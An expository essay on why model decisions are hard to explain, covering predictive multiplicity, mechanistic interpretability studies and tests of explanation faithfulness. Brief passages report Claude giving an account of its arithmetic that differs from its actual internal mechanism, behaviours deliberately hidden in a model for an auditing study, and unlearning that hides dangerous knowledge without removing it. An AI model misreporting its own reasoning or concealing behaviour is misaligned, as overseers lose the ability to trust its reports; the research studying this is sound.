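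*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance for a single model can be at once faithful to that model, stable and complete. Another model may fit the data just as well while relying on a different one of them. The paper proposes averaging over several models, which helps someone studying the data but no longer describes the one model that refused the applicant.

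### A different model from the same data

So far, every altered run has used the same weights. If the lender had trained its model, the weights would also have causes, and no change to the input could reveal those causes.

Suppose everyone in the training data with arrears lived in a flagged postcode, and everyone without arrears lived elsewhere. A model that ignores postcodes and a model that ignores arrears would fit these data equally well. The random numbers that set the starting weights might determine which one the lender gets. A new applicant who earns 2,000 euros, has no arrears and lives in a flagged postcode would get a loan from the first model and a refusal from the second. Once the lender has fixed the model, every replay gives the same answer without showing that the decision depended on the random starting weights.

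Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* that this happens with real data. They retrained models on randomly resampled versions of the same records and measured how often two of the resulting models agree about a person. If B0 of B models predict one outcome and B1 the other, the share of pairs that agree is 1 − 2·B0·B1/(B(B − 1)). With 101 models, it is 1 if all agree and about 0.5 if they split 50 to 51.

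For one type of model trained on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend, agreement was below 0.7 in about half of the cases. It was about 0.5 in nearly a quarter, so choosing one of the models amounted to tossing a coin for those people. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a system should make no prediction when agreement is low, but a threshold of 0.75 would leave almost half of the COMPAS cases without one.

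Changing only the random seed can change a model's decisions. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained sets of 50 medical imaging networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The networks' accuracies were statistically indistinguishable, with two exceptions among 1,000. Yet the share of images on which networks in the same set disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024), about 30% of decisions on whether a text was toxic could change with the seed, including some on which human reviewers were unanimous.

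These experiments may understate the problem. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found on artificial data that changing the training settings but not the training data misses many conflicting predictions.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports on 78 similarly accurate models built for Catalonia's prisons. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time. This looks far better than the content-moderation figure because the two studies count differently. In about 30% of cases, there was at least one disagreement among the models, much the same share as for toxic texts. Most of these cases were close to the threshold, where a prediction deserves less confidence anyway. For these cases, the paper recommends using whichever model gives the prisoner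 the lowest risk.

The 78 models often agreed even though they weighted the same facts quite differently, so two models can refuse the same person for different reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, also found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially if one was built from decision trees and the other was linear. An explanation of the lender's decision has to come from the model the lender used, even if a simpler model would have made the same decision.

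An arbitrary score doesn't always lead to an arbitrary decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) showed admissions officers at a selective US university a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. On average, showing officers the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. But the officers also read essays and recommendation letters and had no score threshold to apply, whereas a lender that refuses everyone with a score of 0 or less bases those refusals on the score alone.

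### Tracing a decision to the training data

The outcomes in the training data also depend partly on luck. If a borrower has a one-in-five chance of missing a payment, the lender's records show only whether they missed it. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats the recorded outcomes as one random draw and shows that training on another, equally plausible draw would produce a model that gives the same person a different prediction.

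To find out whether particular records caused a decision, the lender can retrain the model without them and see whether the decision changes. For example, it might suspect that one branch's old loans made the model more likely to refuse applicants from a certain postcode. But a new seed alone can change a decision, so a single retrained model is weak evidence. The lender needs to train several models with those loans and several without them, then compare how often each group refuses the applicant. Recording the training seeds helps others repeat the experiment, but the lender still needs several models.

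Retraining a large language model to test every suspicion would be far too expensive, so researchers use approximations such as influence functions. These estimate from the finished model how its output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. They can point to examples worth investigating, but they can fail in the same way as the one-at-a-time test on the credit model. If the training data contain a thousand near-copies of a text, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all of them would change the model's behavior.

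## Finding the mechanism inside a network

Rerunning a model with different inputs or training data can show what a decision depended on, but not how the network got from the input to the output. Researchers usually can't explain that process, even though they can read every weight, measure every internal value exactly, change any of them in the middle of a run and repeat the experiment with the same result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who can see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Unlike physicists, who look for mathematics that describes what they observe, these researchers already have the mathematics and run experiments to understand it.

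### What a mechanistic explanation has to contain

An explanation of the credit model's mechanism has to cover what h2 and h3 are for. The model takes 2 points off an applicant's score for arrears, a flagged postcode or both. h2 counts how many of the two apply, and h3 counts any beyond the first, cancelling the penalty for the second.

In 1982 the vision researcher David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can understand a machine that processes information. At the computational level, they know what the machine computes and why that suits its task. At the algorithmic level, they know how it represents its inputs and outputs, and which steps lead from one to the other. At the implementation level, they know how its physical parts carry out those steps. For a neural network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the multiplications by the weights and the hardware at the implementation level,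 where people know essentially everything. A full trace also belongs at that level, while the rule about marks, which someone had to work out, belongs at the algorithmic level.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network, which turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token, but not the sampling rule, tools and databases around it. If the lender's assistant refuses a loan because a database returned the wrong arrears, such an explanation covers only what the network did with the wrong entry. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not to a fiction that happens to predict well. A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect, so neither a correlation nor a statement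 of purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood", is enough. A falsifiable explanation is one that an experiment could show to be wrong.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can match a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's internal values, layer by layer. Suppose a rival lender's model uses h2 = max(0, x2) and h3 = max(0, x3 − x2), and subtracts 2 points for each unit of h2 and of h3. Its h2 detects arrears, and its h3 detects a flagged postcode without arrears. The rival model gives every applicant the same score as the original, so a description of how the rival works would be behaviourally faithful to the original but wrong about what happens inside it.

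### Looking for the function of a transistor

We can test whether standard experiments reveal an algorithm by trying them on a machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods that neuroscientists use on brains to the processor of an early Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. With that wiring map, a simulator could reproduce the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, generating about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete, repeatable record of a deterministic machine.

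They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Then they imitated a lesion study, in which scientists find out what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

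No transistor is dedicated to a particular game. The transistors belong to circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the broken circuit while starting up. Jonas and Kording's experiment meets Woodward's standard for a causal claim, because disabling a transistor changes whether the game starts. But it doesn't show what the transistor does, and they think the result is unlikely to carry over to other games.

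Their other methods had similar problems. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting that brightness. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity correctly identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory, but this did little to explain how the chip processes information.

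Electrical engineering students learn a much better explanation of how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and may then use its arithmetic unit to add two stored numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy, even with unlimited data.

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs greatly from a chip that a small team designed in a few years. They also think the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can meet that condition by training a network to do only one thing.

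### A network that adds by turning a clock hand

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a limit, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too.

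From the weights and internal values, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and looks for the answer that fits the total best. The same method works on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270° and the number 5 is at 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so 9 becomes (0, −1) and 5 becomes (−0.87, 0.5), rounded to two decimals. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

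- cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B = 0·(−0.87) − (−1)·0.5 = 0.5
- sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B = (−1)·(−0.87) + 0·0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The calculation never produces the number 14 or subtracts 12 from it.

To turn the angle into an answer, the network gives each candidate answer, at angle C, the score cos(A + B − C), which is 1 if the candidate is right and lower otherwise. By a third identity, this equals cos(A + B)·cos C + sin(A + B)·sin C. Each candidate's cos C and sin C are the same for every sum, so the network can store them in its weights.

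With a single clock hand, the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87, not far below the 1 that the right answer gets. On a clock with 113 hours the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, and a small error could put one of them ahead. The network therefore repeats the calculation with hands that move several hours for each unit, and adds up the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second hand that moves five hours for each unit gives these results:

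| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | First hand | Second hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the next-best answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five such hands, which moved 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps for each unit. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing any one of the five made its predictions much worse.

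A trace of one sum lists the values of 512 neurons. The explanation adds what those neurons are for, with 433 of them mostly following the pattern of a single hand. It also covers all 12,769 sums, so a person who understands it knows why the network correctly adds pairs that weren't in its training data.

Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues see a change that the network's answers did not reveal. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the clock method, while its results on both the training pairs and the other pairs hardly changed. It then discarded the memorised answers, and its results on the other pairs suddenly improved. Replaying a training pair on copies of the network saved at pass 1,400 and pass 14,000 would give the same correct answer, although the first copy would be using a memorised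 answer and the second would be calculating it.

### One task, more than one algorithm

Fully trained networks can also solve the same task in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can lead networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. The number of frequencies, or clock hands, also varies. Small transformers use only a few, but simple networks without attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text) used every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113.

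*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how the waves arise in two-layer networks. It attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that happen to start from favourable random weights come to dominate the others. As with the loan models that differed only in their seeds, chance at the start of training can have a lasting effect on the result.

An explanation of one network may therefore be false of another that gives exactly the same answers. A trace distinguishes the two because their internal values differ, as they do in the two lenders' models. But it takes analysis to show whether the difference is important, such as remembering answers versus calculating them, or minor, such as using five hands instead of six.

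Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a right way to divide a network into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, although the most useful explanation for a person depends on their knowledge and goals. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues doubt that there is one true division. They think interpretability researchers should choose the level that suits their purpose, as biologists do when they study organs, cells or molecules without regarding any of these as the only real mechanism.

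There is a good case that how much detail an explanation needs depends on the researcher's purpose, but not every disagreement about a mechanism does. A network that has memorized an answer will behave differently on new inputs from one that calculates it, whatever the researcher's purpose.

### Tracing Claude's steps

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a small network with one task. Two years later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the company had released to customers in October 2024. They used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had tried on a smaller, 18-layer model.

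Lindsey and colleagues assumed that individual neurons were the wrong parts to study, because a typical neuron seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several of them. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for Claude's neurons, made up of 30 million *features*. These are artificial neurons that are rarely active and often correspond to a concept that people recognise. A researcher finds out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

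For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature increases or decreases the activity of others, ending at the token the model produces. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little and group related features by hand. Because the replacement doesn't reproduce Claude's internal values exactly, they add correction terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original run's attention patterns, which record where in the text the model took information from. The graph therefore explains what happened given those patterns, but not how the patterns arose.

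In one example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", an answer it could have memorised from a similar sentence. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The model also uses a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the model itself, its answer changed to "Sacramento".

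Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three conditions for saying that an internal pattern *represents* something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information, and somebody must be able to mislead the network by planting the pattern where it doesn't belong. The Texas features meet all three. The transistors that tracked the screen's brightness met the first condition but not the second, because the chip did not use their activity to set the brightness.

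A trace of the Dallas prompt would contain the numbers from which the researchers computed these features, but not the word "Texas", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The graph shows Texas as an intermediate step, which lets researchers predict what should happen if they change it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same method showed how Claude adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, the model follows two paths at once, one approximating the sum and the other finding its last digit. In the first, features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. In the second, a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table takes the final 6 and 9 and indicates a sum ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

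The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its output described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This school method correctly justifies the answer, but the graph shows no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while it learned to add them through a different process in training. At temperature 0, with deterministic software, a replay would reproduce this incorrect account of its method word for word every time. Written reasoning therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it as a record of what a model did.

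The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In one example, the model had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It could get 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. It would be very hard to guess from a trace of this run alone that the model was doing arithmetic, let alone reusing a part from ordinary sums.

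Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model, because even the successful cases they published capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. When the model had to give the opposite of "small", for example, an important part of the calculation seemed to work by changing where the model's attention went, which the graphs cannot show.

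A lender that used this method on its assistant might therefore explain one refusal but not the next, even though it could reproduce both exactly.

### Are single neurons already understandable?

Since then, researchers have automated some of the work and questioned whether they need replacement features at all. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that traces a circuit, groups its parts and writes descriptions of them without a person's help. It also notes that researchers found very similar two-step circuits for the question about Dallas in a Claude Haiku model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from another company, so the Texas step is unlikely to be specific to one model.

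In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the Llama circuit by tracing the model's own neurons. According to their measurements, neurons describe a computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, a widely used kind of replacement. An explanation in terms of neurons refers to parts of the model itself, while one that uses replacement features may be true only of the replacement, so researchers have to check it against the original.

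In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find some of the best-known evidence for superposition in image models. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs.

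On this view, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began by detecting one thing and came to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally, because the figure depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

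The answer also depends on whether a researcher examines what activates a neuron or what the neuron adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, examines both. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to represent two unrelated concepts, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

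In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address how many neurons an explanation needs. They call neurons sparse, concisely describable and predictable. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer of one mixture-of-experts model and set the rest to 0. Keeping 320 out of 4,096 raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

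inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models using the same allowance of 2.9%. Larger models did need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token. Someone who wants to explain its output has more to read, even if every neuron makes sense.

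Each transistor in the games chip is a simple switch that engineers understand completely, but this did not help Jonas and Kording recover the chip's organisation. A neuron for the *Titanic* is much more informative than a switch, so language models may be considerably easier to understand. Still, a list of 320 well-labelled neurons per layer is closer to a parts list than to an explanation, because somebody has to find out how the neurons work together, as with h2 and h3 in the credit model. The labels may also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

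It is also unclear how widely the findings apply. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it holds for models whose designs are secret. The post also notes that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to explain harmful behaviour and anticipate it in future models, so labelling neurons is only a means to that end.

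Shone and Dunlap (2026) report early results toward that aim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They identified neurons that respond to harmful text. These usually detected such text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model through extra training.

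Shone and Dunlap then examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Such a model answers questions on the subject wrongly, and a replay will reproduce those answers whether the knowledge is gone or only inaccessible. They compared each model's neurons with those of the version before this training and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

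## Testing whether a proposed mechanism is the real one

An analysis of a network is itself a computation, so researchers can repeat it and get the same explanation every time, even if the analysis is flawed and the explanation is wrong.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, one in 20 tests on pure noise comes out positive, so 1,000 such tests will produce about 50 false positives. Rerunning the analysis on the same scans would find the same places again.

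Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from BERT, an older language model, after giving it random weights. When they fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its internal values matched whether a sentence was positive or negative, even though the network had never learned anything. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these matches, but other false explanations survive the correction, so researchers also have to test the explanation itself.

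### Same outputs, different steps

The logical function XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One procedure for computing it checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and returns 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and returns 1 if either check succeeds.

Both procedures give the right output for all four possible inputs, so outputs alone cannot show which one a network uses. Their steps differ, however. For the input (1, 1), both checks succeed in the first procedure and both fail in the second.

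Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" only to the extent that it correctly describes the steps the network takes. They consider the clock-hand account of modular addition a good example. Some other published explanations match the network less well. When researchers replace part of a network with one of these explanations, the network's performance changes noticeably.

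Checking that an explanation is faithful to the model's internal values can rule out a false explanation, but not a useless one. A full trace, for example, matches those values perfectly for its one input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the trace is a trivial explanation, and even a formal proof that this input leads to this output, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

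### Four tests and how they go wrong

The simplest test is to remove a component and see what happens. If the network works just as well without it, an explanation that treats the component as essential is doubtful. However, another part of the network may have taken over its function. Similarly, when someone removes only the arrears in the credit model, the flagged postcode still leads to a refusal.

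A stricter version of the test checks for such backups. Researchers remove the same parts from the whole network and from the proposed *circuit*, the subset of the network that supposedly does the job. If the network keeps working and the circuit doesn't, the circuit is incomplete. A circuit can also be too large, if it includes parts whose removal makes no difference, whatever else is removed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that a circuit cannot always match the network's outputs, be complete and contain nothing unnecessary at once.

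Another test copies an internal value from one run into another. Suppose we run both XOR procedures on (1, 0), but replace the result of each procedure's first check with its result from a run on (0, 1). In the first procedure, the check is whether at least one input is 1. That is true in both runs, so the output is still 1. In the second, the check is whether only the first input is 1. The copied result is false, so the output becomes 0. If a researcher believes that a network uses the second procedure, but the matching swap leaves its output at 1, the researcher has the wrong procedure or is looking in the wrong part of the network.

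*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. A high score can be misleading because a copied value may activate a pathway that is normally inactive. The output then changes as predicted, but through a different mechanism from the proposed one.

Researchers can also check whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it. An explanation that works only on the original examples probably describes those examples more than the network.

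Finally, researchers can apply the same analysis to a network with the same design but random weights. If the explanation fits the random network equally well, the fit is no evidence that training produced the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues point out that only 20 random versions are needed to reach the usual significance threshold. If the explanation fits the trained network better than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05. Researchers can also reset a single block of layers to see whether a finding depends on what that block learned.

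### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Competing explanations can pass the same tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and published explanations that both seemed valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively to see how many rival explanations there can be. One network computed XOR with two layers of three neurons each between the inputs and the output. They tested every possible circuit on its own, deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

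The neuron h2 in the credit model can be interpreted in two ways. It adds 1 for arrears and 1 for a flagged postcode, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who treats both 1 and 2 as "yes" will interpret h2 as an OR gate, while someone who treats only 2 as "yes" will interpret it as an AND gate.

Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that could correspond to each algorithm's steps. They found 159 arrangements, including some for each algorithm, in which every swap of internal values had the predicted effect.

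As the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

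The circuit counts partly reflect a weak test, which runs each circuit by itself. A circuit may behave differently when the rest of the network is running. The 159 arrangements are harder to dismiss because they passed the swapping test inside the intact network. Nobody knows whether the problem is as bad in large language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that it may not be, but think anyone who believes this should show why the problem would disappear.

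Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a good reply when two explanations serve different purposes or describe different levels of detail. But Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed, which means that many of their explanations do compete.

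Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network contains one ideal explanation. They defend this view with an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. By the same reasoning, an explanation that predicts the values at every layer and remains accurate under interventions is probably close to the real mechanism. The XOR experiments weaken this argument, because explanations of small networks often meet both conditions while contradicting one another. A researcher who is sure that a single true algorithm exists still needs evidence to identify it.

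### Mechanisms in networks that have learned nothing

Swapping tests need a translation between a network's internal values and the steps of an algorithm. In *causal abstraction*, the theory behind these tests, a network implements an algorithm if, under some translation, interventions on the network correspond to interventions on the algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotating the space of internal values, but the theory doesn't require this.

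Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on how powerful the translation between network and algorithm can be, any algorithm for a task counts as implemented by any network that solves the task, under certain assumptions. These include that every layer keeps all the information about the input, and that each layer can take values that lead to any of the possible outputs. Roughly speaking, a powerful enough translation can then recover the input and do the algorithm's work itself, so a perfect match gives no evidence about how the network solves the task.

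One test used Pythia, a family of open language models. In an example sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses a name based on the order in which the names appear. When the translation between the model's internal states and the algorithm's steps was flexible, the algorithm matched perfectly even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

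Testing on new inputs exposed at least some of these false matches. The match was poor when the test sentences used names that were not in the translation's own training data.

There is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear translation might miss it. Sutter and colleagues recommend requiring linear translations when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be.

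Sparse autoencoders, which replace a network's internal values with features that people can label, have a related problem because they find features that look meaningful even in transformers with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether these tools beat random baselines.

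A network with random weights still passes on differences between its inputs. A feature might therefore respond mainly to texts about Texas even though the network doesn't use the information. Swapping Claude's Texas features for California ones gave better evidence, because it changed the model's answer.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state which questions an explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure an explanation's errors. They would then compare the result with those from random networks and report how much it varies when they change the data or the seed. In their experiments on classifiers that read information from internal values, the comparison with random networks eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

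How researchers should deal with rival explanations depends on why there are so many. If the method can fit almost anything, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation it allows. If the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior alone, they need more varied interventions to tell which ones matter and when. Some researchers may prefer to improve each method separately, but Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far have been statistical controls.

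### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of inputs. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. This proof is exact but gives no insight into how the model works.

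Gross and colleagues found that the models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the numbers they attend to. This makes shorter proofs possible.

For the input 17, 8, 52, 30, the first of the shorter proofs checks only related inputs that keep the largest number, 52, and the final number, 30, and contain at most one other value. Examples are 17, 17, 52, 30 and 8, 8, 52, 30. If the model gets all the related inputs right, it must also get the original right. Roughly, this is because the model mixes the numbers in proportion to their attention weights, and a mixture of two distracting numbers can't distort the answer more than the worse of the two would alone. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

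Still shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, so these proofs can treat all numbers well below the largest as a group. They assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
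| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder worst-case estimate | 2 million | 34.9% |

The crude estimate takes the worst case for each of two parts of the calculation separately, even when the two cases cannot occur together. The better estimate uses the finding that one part barely varies.

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. But among proofs that relied on the same simplification, the guarantee was stronger for models that fitted the simplification more closely. The strength of the guarantee can therefore measure how good the explanation is. A mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee, or to a proof no shorter than it would be without the explanation. It cannot lead to a false guarantee, because the argument holds for any weights.

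The method has so far been hard to extend. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices in the model, each error was small, but they could not rule out that the errors would add up in the worst possible way. Their upper limit on the total error was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest that future work could estimate the typical error instead of the worst one, but the result would no longer be certain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list two later studies that use compact proofs, one of them by the researchers who pointed out the contradiction between the two teams' explanations. They add that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

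### Choosing between the survivors

When several explanations pass the available tests, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest comparing their *explanatory virtues*, the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

A fruitful explanation predicts data that were not available when it was proposed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data and subtracting the explanation's complexity. They call an explanation "hard to vary" if no small change to it would raise this score. For example, an engineer could patch a faulty account of the credit model by adding an exception for each applicant it gets wrong. Each exception improves the fit but makes the account more complex. If the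 added complexity outweighs the improvement in fit, removing the exceptions raises the score.

Simplicity is harder to define. A simpler explanation could be one that posits fewer things, has a shorter description or follows from a shorter computer program, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder partly by how few features are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging it by description length instead gives a principled way to choose its number of features.

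They also value unification, explaining several behaviours with the same parts. For example, Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 contributed to both an ordinary sum and the date of a journal volume. They think sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis neglect unification, while compact proofs, which Jaburi has also worked on, take account of many of the virtues.

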